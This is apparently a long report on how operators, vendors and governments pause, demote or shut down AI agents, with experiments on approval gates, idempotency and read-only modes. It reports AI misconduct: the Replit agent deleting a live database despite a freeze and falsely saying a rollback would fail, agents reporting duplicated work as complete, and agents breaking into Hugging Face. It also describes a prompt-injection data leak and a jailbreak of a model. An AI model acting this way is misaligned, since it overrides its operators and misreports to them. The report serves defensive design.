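An action can run while a task is paused for approval because a framework can run several branches of the task in the same step, and a request for approval suspends only its own branch. Any other action in that step finishes before the framework passes the request to anyone, so even an instant rejection comes too late to stop it. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as an approval request ran during the pause, but none of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

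LangGraph resumes a paused section of a program from the beginning of that section, so actions before the pause run twice. LangChain, which develops LangGraph, documents this and tells developers to put side effects after the pause or make them safe to repeat. It also advises rechecking prices and stock after a long pause. The other frameworks that Khan tested for this failure record completed work and do not repeat it.

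When an action takes effect after its task has been stopped, the cause is often a tool running in a separate thread, which the framework cannot interrupt. In a variant of this failure, CrewAI reports a timeout only after the action has taken effect. OpenAI's framework avoids the problem by not allowing time limits on tools it can't interrupt.

Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that tend to produce parallel calls. An action ran during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs (18%). This happened in 133 of the 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. Whenever a model requested a consequential action alongside a harmless one, the test program put the consequential action and the approval request on parallel branches, and the action always ran. The 18% therefore measures how often models make such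 requests on tasks that encourage them.

On ordinary tasks the failure seems to be rare. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o and Claude called tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. In 71 of these, the model requested an action that would need approval, but never together with a harmless lookup. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time, although GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of the 52 turns in which it requested such an action. Khan also found 13 public reports of related bugs. Some described repeated work or runs that continued after cancellation, but none described an action taking effect while a person was deciding whether to approve it.

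Khan calls the gap latent because it depends on the models' usual behavior, which the frameworks do not enforce. On five tasks that each had two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. The simplest remedy is to run consequential actions one at a time, which makes such tasks slower.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's own remedy, SoundGate, keeps actions parallel but makes each one wait for permission from a separate program. A short wrapper around each tool, 22 lines in Python, submits the run's identifier, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

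1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released the same action in this run, it refuses.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

Holding actions until they are released prevents the approval failure, and refusing repeated actions prevents double execution. The cancellation rule blocks late actions from cancelled runs, including timed-out runs that the orchestrator cancels. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no action ran during a pause. The design guarantees this result as long as every action must pass through the gate (complete mediation), because a wrapped tool cannot act without a release. To enforce this condition, Khan also tested ways for the operating system to block network connections that bypass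 the gate.

The gate adds little delay. In 20 τ-bench episodes that lasted 30 to 40 seconds, it released all 20 legitimate changes and delayed each by a median of 1.1 milliseconds. When it also saved each decision to disk, so that a crash wouldn't erase it, the median delay was roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. But the gate can't undo an action it has already released. If it releases the cancellation of the old seat and a person then rejects the charge, the traveller is left without a seat.

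Khan ran the same tests on Temporal to see whether moving to such a platform would avoid these problems. Temporal prevents double execution because it records the result of each completed step and reuses it on resume. Parallel actions still ran during an approval pause, though Temporal offers no guarantee against this. Actions also took effect after a timeout, and after cancellation if the step sent no heartbeats, the regular signals through which Temporal delivers a cancellation. Steps that sent heartbeats stopped cleanly. Adding SoundGate blocked the parallel action on Temporal too.

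### Resuming without repeating a step

A stop can also come in the middle of a step. Suppose the orchestrator sends the $380 charge and someone kills the orchestrator before the reply arrives. After a restart, the agent has no record of whether the traveller has paid. Sending the charge again may charge the traveller twice, and skipping it may leave the ticket unpaid.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied the same uncertainty after timeouts and server errors, using nine models, six simulated services and 25,930 test episodes. When the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, leading models told to act exactly once nearly always checked first, and repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes. Weaker models repeated it in 18%.

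Checking doesn't help if the original request is still on its way. The agent finds no charge and sends another request, and then the first one arrives. Under these conditions the leading models repeated the action in 56% of episodes. Li proves that better judgement cannot solve this, because a delayed request looks the same to the agent as a lost one until it arrives. Any agent that eventually resends lost requests will therefore also resend late ones, unless it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long.

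An idempotency key, which is a label attached to a request, removes the uncertainty. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and returns the original result if the same key arrives again, so the agent can safely resend the charge. When Li made every service accept keys, the rate of repeated actions fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. Software can prevent both mistakes by building the key from the task and the step, such as "booking 4711, charge", and attaching it automatically. In Li's tests, using software to attach keys to every write raised exactly-once success to 99%.

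Operators shouldn't rely on the agent to report a repeated action, because in 90% of the episodes with one, the agent reported the task as complete.

### When finishing is safer than stopping

Four design rules follow for the booking agent:

1. Every action that changes something carries an idempotency key, which stays the same on every retry.
2. Just before the point of no return, the orchestrator checks whether anyone has ordered a stop and whether the remaining steps can succeed.
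3. Every hold or lock expires by itself, but only after the steps that depend on it have had time to finish. A task that resumes after a pause checks its holds again.
4. The orchestrator writes down each action and its key before sending it, and the result afterwards. It also records how to compensate for the step. It keeps this record outside the model's context, where compaction could lose it.

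Suppose the company has adopted these rules and now charges the card before cancelling the old seat. The manager finds that the agent has been moving some travellers to the wrong flights, and orders a stop while 40 rebookings are in progress. In 25 of them, the agent has not yet cancelled the old seat. The check before cancellation stops these 25, unpaid holds expire, and the company can use the record to find the travellers who are owed $380.

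The other 15 travellers have already lost their old seats. Suppose they are all now booked on a 6 pm flight instead of a 10 pm one and don't know it yet, and staff can't reach their cases until 5:30. If the company kills these tasks and half the travellers miss the flight, at a cost of $600 each, killing the tasks costs $4,500. If the company finishes the tasks instead, some travellers may still be on the wrong flight. If one in five are, and finishing adds $100 to the cost of correcting each mistake, finishing costs $300. The email also gives those travellers a chance to notice the mistake themselves.

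An ordinary program with its own credentials can finish these tasks without the faulty agent, because all the choices are already in the record. It can issue the refunds, update the bookings and send a standard email. If the agent had sent a refund request and received no reply, the program sends the request again with the same key. The manager can therefore kill the agent at 2 pm and still have the 15 rebookings finished within minutes.

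The manager still has to consider whether the fault affects the remaining steps. If the agent may also have recorded the wrong refund amounts, the program should update the bookings and send the emails, but leave the refunds for staff to check. The travellers can wait a few days for their money, but they need to know about the 6 pm flight now.

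## Reducing an agent to read-only or draft-only work

The travel company's cleanup program could update bookings while leaving refunds for staff to check. An operator can similarly demote an agent, which means cutting its permissions while it keeps running, for example to reading or drafting only. Customers still get some service, but demotion stops the harm only if the agent was causing it through the permissions it has lost.

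### The steps

| Step | What the shop's agent can do | What the shop removes, and where |
|---|---|---|
| Full action | Issue refunds and send email unaided | Nothing |
| Action with approval | Request a refund, which goes out once a person approves it | The ability to act alone, at the tool gateway |
| Drafts only | Put a proposed refund or email in a queue | The agent's refund and email credentials, at the payment service and mail server |
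| Reading only | Look up orders and answer questions | Write access to the queue and the order records, at the database |
| Off | Nothing | Model calls, all credentials and running processes |

The approval and draft steps can look identical to a reviewer, who sees a proposed refund and a button in both. An agent that needs approval can still reach the payment service, so a faulty gate can let a refund through before anyone approves it, as Khan found in several frameworks. A draft-only agent can't reach the service, and staff issue the refund with their own credentials. Product labels don't always make this difference clear. The "auto-approve" setting in Gupta's talk for AI Engineer, for example, still requires a person to confirm each action.

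The shop can use a separate flag for each tool to put it at a different step. It should also update the agent's instructions, or the agent may tell customers that a refund is on its way when the refund is still waiting for review.

Those instructions can't replace the change in permissions. The model may not follow them, but a service will reject any write without the right credentials.

### The Replit database

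In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with the AI agent of Replit, a platform for creating software by chatting. The agent deleted the app's live database even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, according to Fortune (2025). The database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes, according to SaaStr, the software-business community that Lemkin founded.

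The app had one database for both development and live data. The agent needed write access to build the app, so it could also delete live records. SaaStr found no way to enforce a freeze on the platform. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin recovered the data but lost about 100 hours of work on the app, which was still a demo.

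Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a "planning/chat-only mode".

Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit first separated the development and live databases for new apps, and that developers had to move changes into the live database by hand. Under the current rules in Replit's *Development and production*, the agent has no permission to modify the live database and reads from a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure go live when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any that could delete data and waits for approval, but a careless approval can still destroy records. For example, if a user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, the column's data is lost.

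Replit added the planning mode in September 2025, according to Replit (2025). In this mode, the agent answers questions and writes task lists without changing code or data, as Replit's *Plan mode* explains. SaaStr doubted that the mode would enforce a freeze, and a user can end it with one click on "Build here". Because of a serious bug, turning the mode on partway through a conversation had no effect and gave no warning until a fix that Replit (2026) announced in April. An operator would need to turn it on mid-conversation in an emergency.

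Another guide, Replit's *Plan vs build mode*, describes planning without a separate mode. The user asks for a plan and has to say explicitly if the agent should not go on to build it. Like Lemkin's eleven warnings, that instruction is a request the agent could disregard, but the separate databases would now protect the live data.

### Read-only modes in other products

Supabase, a database host, offers a server that gives agents tools for working with its databases. According to Supabase, when an operator turns on read-only mode, the server runs every query as a database user without write permission. The database itself then rejects a deletion, however the agent words the command. Even so, Supabase advises customers not to connect agents to live data.

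GitHub, which hosts software projects, recommends its tool server's read-only mode for safe exploration. Code reproduced in Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* shows that in this mode the server lists only the tools its developers have labelled read-only. The mode does not change the permissions of the agent's access token.

Limiting the token's permissions matters when the read-only filter fails. A user reported on GitHub that in version 0.31.0, the read-only setting had no effect when the server ran over HTTP, the protocol that websites use, and demonstrated this by creating a new branch (a separate line of changes) in a project. If the token had lacked write permission, GitHub would have rejected the branch despite the bug. A GitHub code change then applied the setting to all HTTP requests. The server's documentation on GitHub recommends granting tokens only the permissions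 they need. The database company MongoDB tells customers to combine its server's read-only mode, which is off by default, with a read-only database user.

Coding agents have similar modes. In one of its modes, OpenAI's Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the operating system enforces such limits, which also cover programs the agent starts. Claude Code's plan mode is looser. It blocks edits until the user approves a plan, but it may run commands that a second model has judged safe, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users can't change modes by asking the agent in chat. Notion's *Plan Mode* (2026) describes a planning step for an agent that edits business documents and databases. The step is mainly meant to clarify what the user wants.

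In most of these planning modes, approving the plan lets the agent start making changes. That suits a user who is still working out what to ask for, but an operator containing a fault needs a restriction that stays in place until someone has fixed the cause.

### What a read-only agent can still do

An agent that cannot change records can still disclose them. Supabase gives the example of a support ticket containing instructions for the agent to read a sensitive table and post the contents as a reply. Read-only database access would block that reply if the agent had to write it to the same database, but the agent could still send the data through an email tool or in the address of a web page it requests. Willison (2025) traces such leaks to agents that can read private data, receive text from strangers and send information out. Supabase adds text to query results to discourage the model from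 following instructions in them, but admits that this is not foolproof.

The shop's agent sends information out every time it answers a customer. The shop can't block that channel without ending the service, but it can let the agent read only the logged-in customer's orders. A message that tricks the agent would then reveal only what that customer may already see. Companies can set tighter limits on where agents send information when those agents don't deal with the public. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes letting the company's own coding agents reach expected destinations, blocking unwanted ones and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

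Some reads also cost money or change something. Replit stops charging for a live database's computing after five minutes without a query and resumes at the next query, so a read-only agent that checked for new orders every four minutes would prevent the charges from ever stopping. Opening a one-time link uses it up, and a credit check can leave a mark on the customer's file.

A filter that relies on labels will miss such effects if a developer has labelled the tool read-only. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex requires approval for any tool labelled destructive, even if it also has a read-only label. This rule doesn't help if the developer left out the destructive label.

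An agent's read access may also grow. Replit (2026) announced in February that its agent could now read the logs of live apps to find and fix errors. Logs often contain personal data and text typed by strangers, so operators should recheck what "read-only" includes whenever a vendor adds a data source.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

Draft-only work is safe only if reviewers reject bad drafts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands they approved were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

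A test by Anthropic, reported on the blog Hyrax, is stronger evidence. Human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall over the session. Anthropic used the results to justify making automated review the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. Checking refunds is also a different task from checking commands, and the shop's reviewers may do better.

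If the shop's reviewers caught only 17% of the 60 bad drafts among 3,000, they would stop about ten, and at 5% they would stop three. The shop can measure its reviewers' actual catch rate by adding drafts with known mistakes to the queue, as long as its software prevents those drafts from taking effect.

Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its prompts. They may read plans more carefully, though a plan also contains more to disagree with. The gap is still a reason for the shop to try grouping related refunds, with the grounds for them, instead of asking for one click per refund. The shop could also reserve review for the actions that matter most. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the classifier check all coding work but returns to manual review when the work touches other teams.

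### How many reviewers demotion needs

Suppose the shop's agent normally takes 3,000 actions a day, and a reviewer can check 40 drafts an hour for seven hours. Each reviewer checks 280 a day, so the shop needs 11 reviewers on duty each day. If the agent works every day and each reviewer works five days a week, the shop needs 15 on staff.

With only four reviewers, the shop clears 1,120 drafts a day and the queue grows by 1,880. After five days, 9,400 drafts are waiting, and a new request will wait more than eight working days. Demoting an agent without enough reviewers is a slow shutdown, and it is confusing because the agent keeps accepting requests. If the four reviewers tried to keep up, they would have 34 seconds for each draft instead of 90 and would probably approve more of them out of habit.

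If the drafts are sorted by risk and only one in five needs a person, the shop needs only three reviewers. But the sorting rule has to be independent of the fault. The deleted line in the returns policy affects refunds of every size, so a rule that sends only refunds above $100 to staff would let most of the wrong refunds through. A rule that checks whether a return was recorded would catch them.

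The queue also needs a limit. During the refund fault, the agent would draft 30 wrong refunds a minute, or 1,800 an hour, and the shop would need 45 reviewers to keep up. The shop should instead stop the agent from drafting refunds until an engineer has restored the policy text. Meanwhile, the agent can look up orders and tell customers who want a refund how to reach a member of staff.

### When to demote and when to stop

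Demotion is better than shutdown when the operator knows the cause and the harm comes only from writes. Demotion can also be justified on weaker evidence because it costs less. In the earlier calculation, a full stop cost $300 a minute and was worthwhile if the fault was more than 25% likely to be real. If a read-only agent keeps 70% of its value, demotion costs $90 a minute and is worthwhile if the fault is more than 7.5% likely to be real.

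Read-only mode isn't enough if reading or answering is part of the harm. If a shop's chat agent invents a returns policy, it will keep doing so in read-only mode. Staff could check each answer before it goes out, but a chat customer won't wait long for that. The shop could also disable the affected intent if the classifier is good enough at recognizing it. Otherwise, the shop should switch the agent off.

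Shutdown is also safer if an attacker may have taken control of the agent. The attacker may want customers' data rather than refunds, and an agent in read-only mode can still read that data. Drafts are a risk too, since the attacker can put a malicious link in one for staff to click. If the shop suspects a takeover, it should revoke all the agent's credentials, including those for reading.

If nobody knows the cause, the shop can stop the agent and bring it back in read-only mode after ruling out a compromise and faulty answers.

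### Restoring permissions

Before the agent regains a permission, an engineer should be able to explain the fault and show, by replaying the conversations that went wrong, that the corrected agent handles them properly. Staff should also delete any drafts the agent wrote before the fix, or someone may approve them later.

The shop can then estimate the error rate from new drafts. If reviewers find no errors in 300 drafts in a row, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, assuming reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the same result is consistent with an error rate of about 7%. The shop should have someone who has no queue to clear check a random sample of drafts against the order and payment records.

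Gupta recommends raising autonomy one tool at a time, requiring human confirmation before allowing unattended action. Gupta also suggests releasing changes to an agent to 5% of traffic first, and going no further if the error rate rises more than 2% above normal. Gupta doesn't say in the talk whether the 2% is in percentage points or a relative increase, so the shop has to decide.

If the shop uses percentages, it also needs to allow enough time to detect a change in the error rate. At 3,000 actions a day, 5% is 150 actions, so the shop would expect one or two errors a day at a normal error rate of 1%, and four or five at 3%. Chance could easily hide that difference on a single day, but over ten days the expected totals are 15 and 45. Order lookups can return to normal long before then, but refunds should wait the full ten days.

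## Who holds the switch: vendors, model providers, customers and governments

The shop can remove or restore its agent's permissions only through controls the shop holds, but much of what the agent needs belongs to other companies. One company may supply the model, another may run the platform the shop built the agent on, and a government can order either company to stop.

| Party | What it can see | What it may decide | What it can switch off |
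|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and replies, across all its customers | Whom to serve, and with which models | A model, an account or a type of request |
| Agent platform | Runs and tool calls on its own servers | Which agents and connections to allow | An agent, a connection or a feature, for one customer or all |
| Operator | Its own records, customers and complaints | Whether the agent should do this work | Its own tools and credentials, plus whatever the platform lets it control |
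| Government | Mostly what companies, researchers and victims report | Whether the law permits or requires a stop | Usually nothing directly, so it orders a company to act |

The party that can see a fault often can't stop it. During the refund fault, the model provider handles thousands of polite conversations that end in a $40 refund. It has no record of who returned a kettle, so only the shop can tell that the refunds are wrong. But when an attacker tries the same trick on many companies, each company may see one odd request, while the provider can see the pattern. Anthropic keeps prompts and replies from its Fable 5 model for 30 days because some misuse is visible only across many requests, according to Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*.

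### Agents that the customer cannot stop

Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop control for four agents: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The gap matters less for MobileAgent and n8n because their makers publish the agent software. An operator that runs it on its own server can kill the process, which a HubSpot customer cannot do. These findings date from the end of 2025, and the companies may have added controls since.

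Some agents that have a stop control are still hard to interrupt. Five of the 30 agents, including Perplexity's Comet browser, give users little chance to step in between the request and the result. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a usage limit. Customers of these twelve may learn of a fault from their own records long before the product shows any sign of it.

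A customer without a stop button can often block the agent by revoking its access to services the customer controls. If a shop's agent runs on a vendor's platform but pays refunds through the shop's payment service, the shop can cancel the platform's token for that service. That doesn't work when the agent acts on records inside the vendor's system. HubSpot's agents mostly work on HubSpot's internal databases, so HubSpot's customers depend much more on the vendor's controls.

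People are also slower to use a switch that stops every agent on the platform. If the shop's only switch also stops the stock and delivery agents, and this raises the cost of a stop from $300 to $900 a minute, the manager should wait until the refund fault is more than 75% likely to be real, instead of 25%.

### Vendors that cut off their customers

A vendor can also switch off something its customers rely on. Drift is a website chat agent from the software company Salesloft, and many businesses had connected it to their customer records at Salesforce. In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift access tokens to copy data from hundreds of those businesses. Google's security researchers dated the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace.

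Any customer could have disconnected Drift sooner, but only after noticing a theft carried out with a valid token. The vendors' action protected all customers at once, including those that had noticed nothing, but it also cut off businesses whose data nobody had accessed. It came 12 days after the first thefts, so faster detection would have helped much more than faster revocation.

Model providers routinely cut off access to old models when they retire them. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 for retirement on 15 June 2026, after which calls to them would return errors with no automatic fallback, according to Claude Marketplaces (2026). Customers can plan for a scheduled retirement, but on 12 June they lost access to two much newer models in a single evening.

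### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

On the Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that people could "jailbreak" the models by using carefully chosen prompts to get past their safeguards. The government phoned Anthropic at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and told it to roll back both releases. An Anthropic source told Axios (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to comply, and that the caller cited a national security threat but gave no details.

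Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a written export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from two models, including Fable 5. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced that it would disable both models for all customers and leave its other models running.

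On one customer's account, the cut-off took effect 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that Fable 5 still worked at 9:01 pm. He then ran a script that sent the model a short greeting about once a minute. The greeting at 9:57 pm got a reply, and the one just before 9:59 pm got an error.

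### What customers' systems met

Willison's script received a "404" error, the standard code for something that does not exist, with a message recommending the older Opus 4.8. A program will switch to the recommended model only if a developer has written code for that.

Companies that resell access to models responded to the withdrawal differently. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its Copilot coding products and kept the other Claude models. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* told customers that it did not know if or when the model would return. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* said that direct requests would get an error and that automatic routing would skip the model. It attributed the suspension to "a usage-policy matter with Anthropic", which would have given customers little idea that a government order had caused it.

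A withdrawal like this kills tasks in progress rather than draining them. If the travel company's agent had just cancelled a traveller's old seat, the agent's next model call would have returned an error, and the company would have needed the same safeguards as for its own kill switch.

Operators can reduce the disruption with a model fallback, a setting that names a second model to try when the first is unavailable. Tony Spiro of the software company Cosmic, in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* (2026), presents the episode as putting other companies' integrations at risk overnight, but not those on Cosmic. But the second model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the operator should replay past conversations through it before an emergency. Someone also has to decide when to switch back to the first model.

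A fallback can also undo a stop. If the shop's manager tries to halt the refund agent by blocking its model, and the gateway automatically switches to another, the agent will keep issuing refunds. A stop aimed at an agent should match the agent's identity, so that it applies whichever model the agent uses.

### Two accounts of the reason

Anthropic regards the order as a misunderstanding. It says the technique mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tested less capable models, many found the same vulnerabilities, and every one it tried could write the same exploit.

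Most of the government's account comes from unnamed officials. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, one said the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. The same official said the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, found Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. Other officials accused the company of failing to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

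Outside specialists largely supported Anthropic on the technical point. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, said the response was out of proportion to it. More than 40 security leaders and researchers signed a letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions. If other models can do the same work, the bypass added little danger, but that doesn't settle whether Fable 5's safeguards worked as promised. Anthropic did train a new filter to block the technique.

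### Why an order about foreign nationals stopped everyone

The directive took effect immediately, but it applied to a customer segment defined by nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time. Billing addresses and network locations would not have helped, because they do not distinguish a French citizen working in Chicago from other users there. Many people also reach a model through another company's product, such as a shop's AI agent, without giving Anthropic their name or proof of nationality.

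An approximate check would not have satisfied the order either. If a service had 100 million users, half of them foreign nationals, a check that caught 99% of the foreign nationals would still leave 500,000 with access. Because the order stated no tolerance for errors, the only safe choices were to limit access to people whose nationality someone had already verified or to block everyone.

A second explanation is that the government wanted a full shutdown from the start and used a law about foreign access to get one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after reading the letter and realising that the models would have to go offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the official who spoke to Axios. The two explanations are compatible, because a nationality rule that providers can't apply selectively forces them to cut off everyone.

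Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make a narrower suspension possible next time, but AI companies would have to collect identity documents from a very large number of people who have done nothing wrong.

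### Return in stages

Access returned roughly in order of risk, lowest first. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which can be identified from an access list without checking each user. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, 19 days after the cut-off. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services waited somewhat longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

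The restored model did not behave as before. Anthropic reports that the new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The older Opus 4.8 handles the requests that the filter blocks, so an agent switched back to Fable 5 could have run some of its steps on Opus 4.8. Operators therefore have good reason to treat a restored model as a new release and test it on a small share of traffic first.

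### A vendor's influence as a risk

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the government treated the vendor's continuing influence over its model as the danger. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after it declined to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the label 2–1 on 25 September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

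### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argues that the June order shows the government needs a purpose-built power. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) calls the order a "blunt trade instrument" with no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

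The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. It would cover a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. A large agent platform could therefore fall under the bill even if another company had trained the model, but the shop would not.

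Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from running
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

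Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
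- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Unintended conduct counts as a covered incident only after deaths or very large losses, but concealment and loss of control count even if they cause no harm. The examples of loss of control include altering safety restrictions without permission, so a coding agent that loosened a safety setting to finish a task could create a covered incident.

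Once the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and notify users as far as practicable. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours. The department would then have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force throughout, so a company could be offline for a week before getting an answer. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

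Ordinary violations would cost up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The $20 million maximum is almost 15 days' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from the technology, but less than nine hours' revenue for one that earns $20 billion. The larger company might therefore be able to afford to defy an order for a few days.

The bill would probably not have authorised the June order. Its text allows an emergency order only after a covered incident "has occurred", although Lieu describes the power as applying to models that pose a catastrophic risk. Amazon's researchers had shown that a bypass was possible, but no account of the episode describes deaths, large losses, concealment or a model pursuing its own goal. The definition of a covered incident also excludes incidents during red-teaming (deliberately probing a system for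 flaws in a controlled setting), and Amazon's research may well count as red-teaming.

The same exclusion might apply to the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A court might decide that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that harm to outside systems always counts.

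As of late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require companies that sell advanced models in the United States to build in a kill switch, and would let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first.

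### Stop duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the customer a switch and a duty to use it. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the customer that uses it at work. The main duties about stopping a system apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. They probably wouldn't apply to the shop's refund agent.

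| Who | Duty for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Provider | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure and bring it to a safe state (Article 14) |
| Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules (Article 20) |
| Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it (Article 26) |
| Deployer | Suspend use on finding reason to think that the system may present a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities (Article 26) |

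The division of responsibility reflects what each party can see and control. The deployer sees the effects on applicants or borrowers but can't add a stop button to someone else's product. The provider can add one but may not know that a particular bank is using the system badly. National authorities can order either of them to act.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for most of these duties to start, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. General-purpose models have a separate timetable. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model, and to fine providers that don't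 comply.

### Where the switch should sit

Customers have the best claim to a switch for faults in their own business. A shop, for example, knows which refunds are wrong, what an hour without the agent costs and which tasks must be finished first. But a customer may profit from an agent that harms other people. If the shop's agent sent misleading sales messages that raised revenue, the shop would have little reason to turn it off. Customers also cannot stop an attack they cannot see, as the Drift thefts showed.

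A vendor that holds the switch can protect thousands of customers with one action, and it already has the technical access that everyone else has to ask for. But it doesn't know what each customer's agents are doing when it stops them. Cutting off a model may be harmless to a shop at night but dangerous to a hospital that uses it to sort urgent messages. The vendor may also want to stop agents later or sooner than its customers would, because it earns money while agents run but faces large penalties if it defies an order to stop them.

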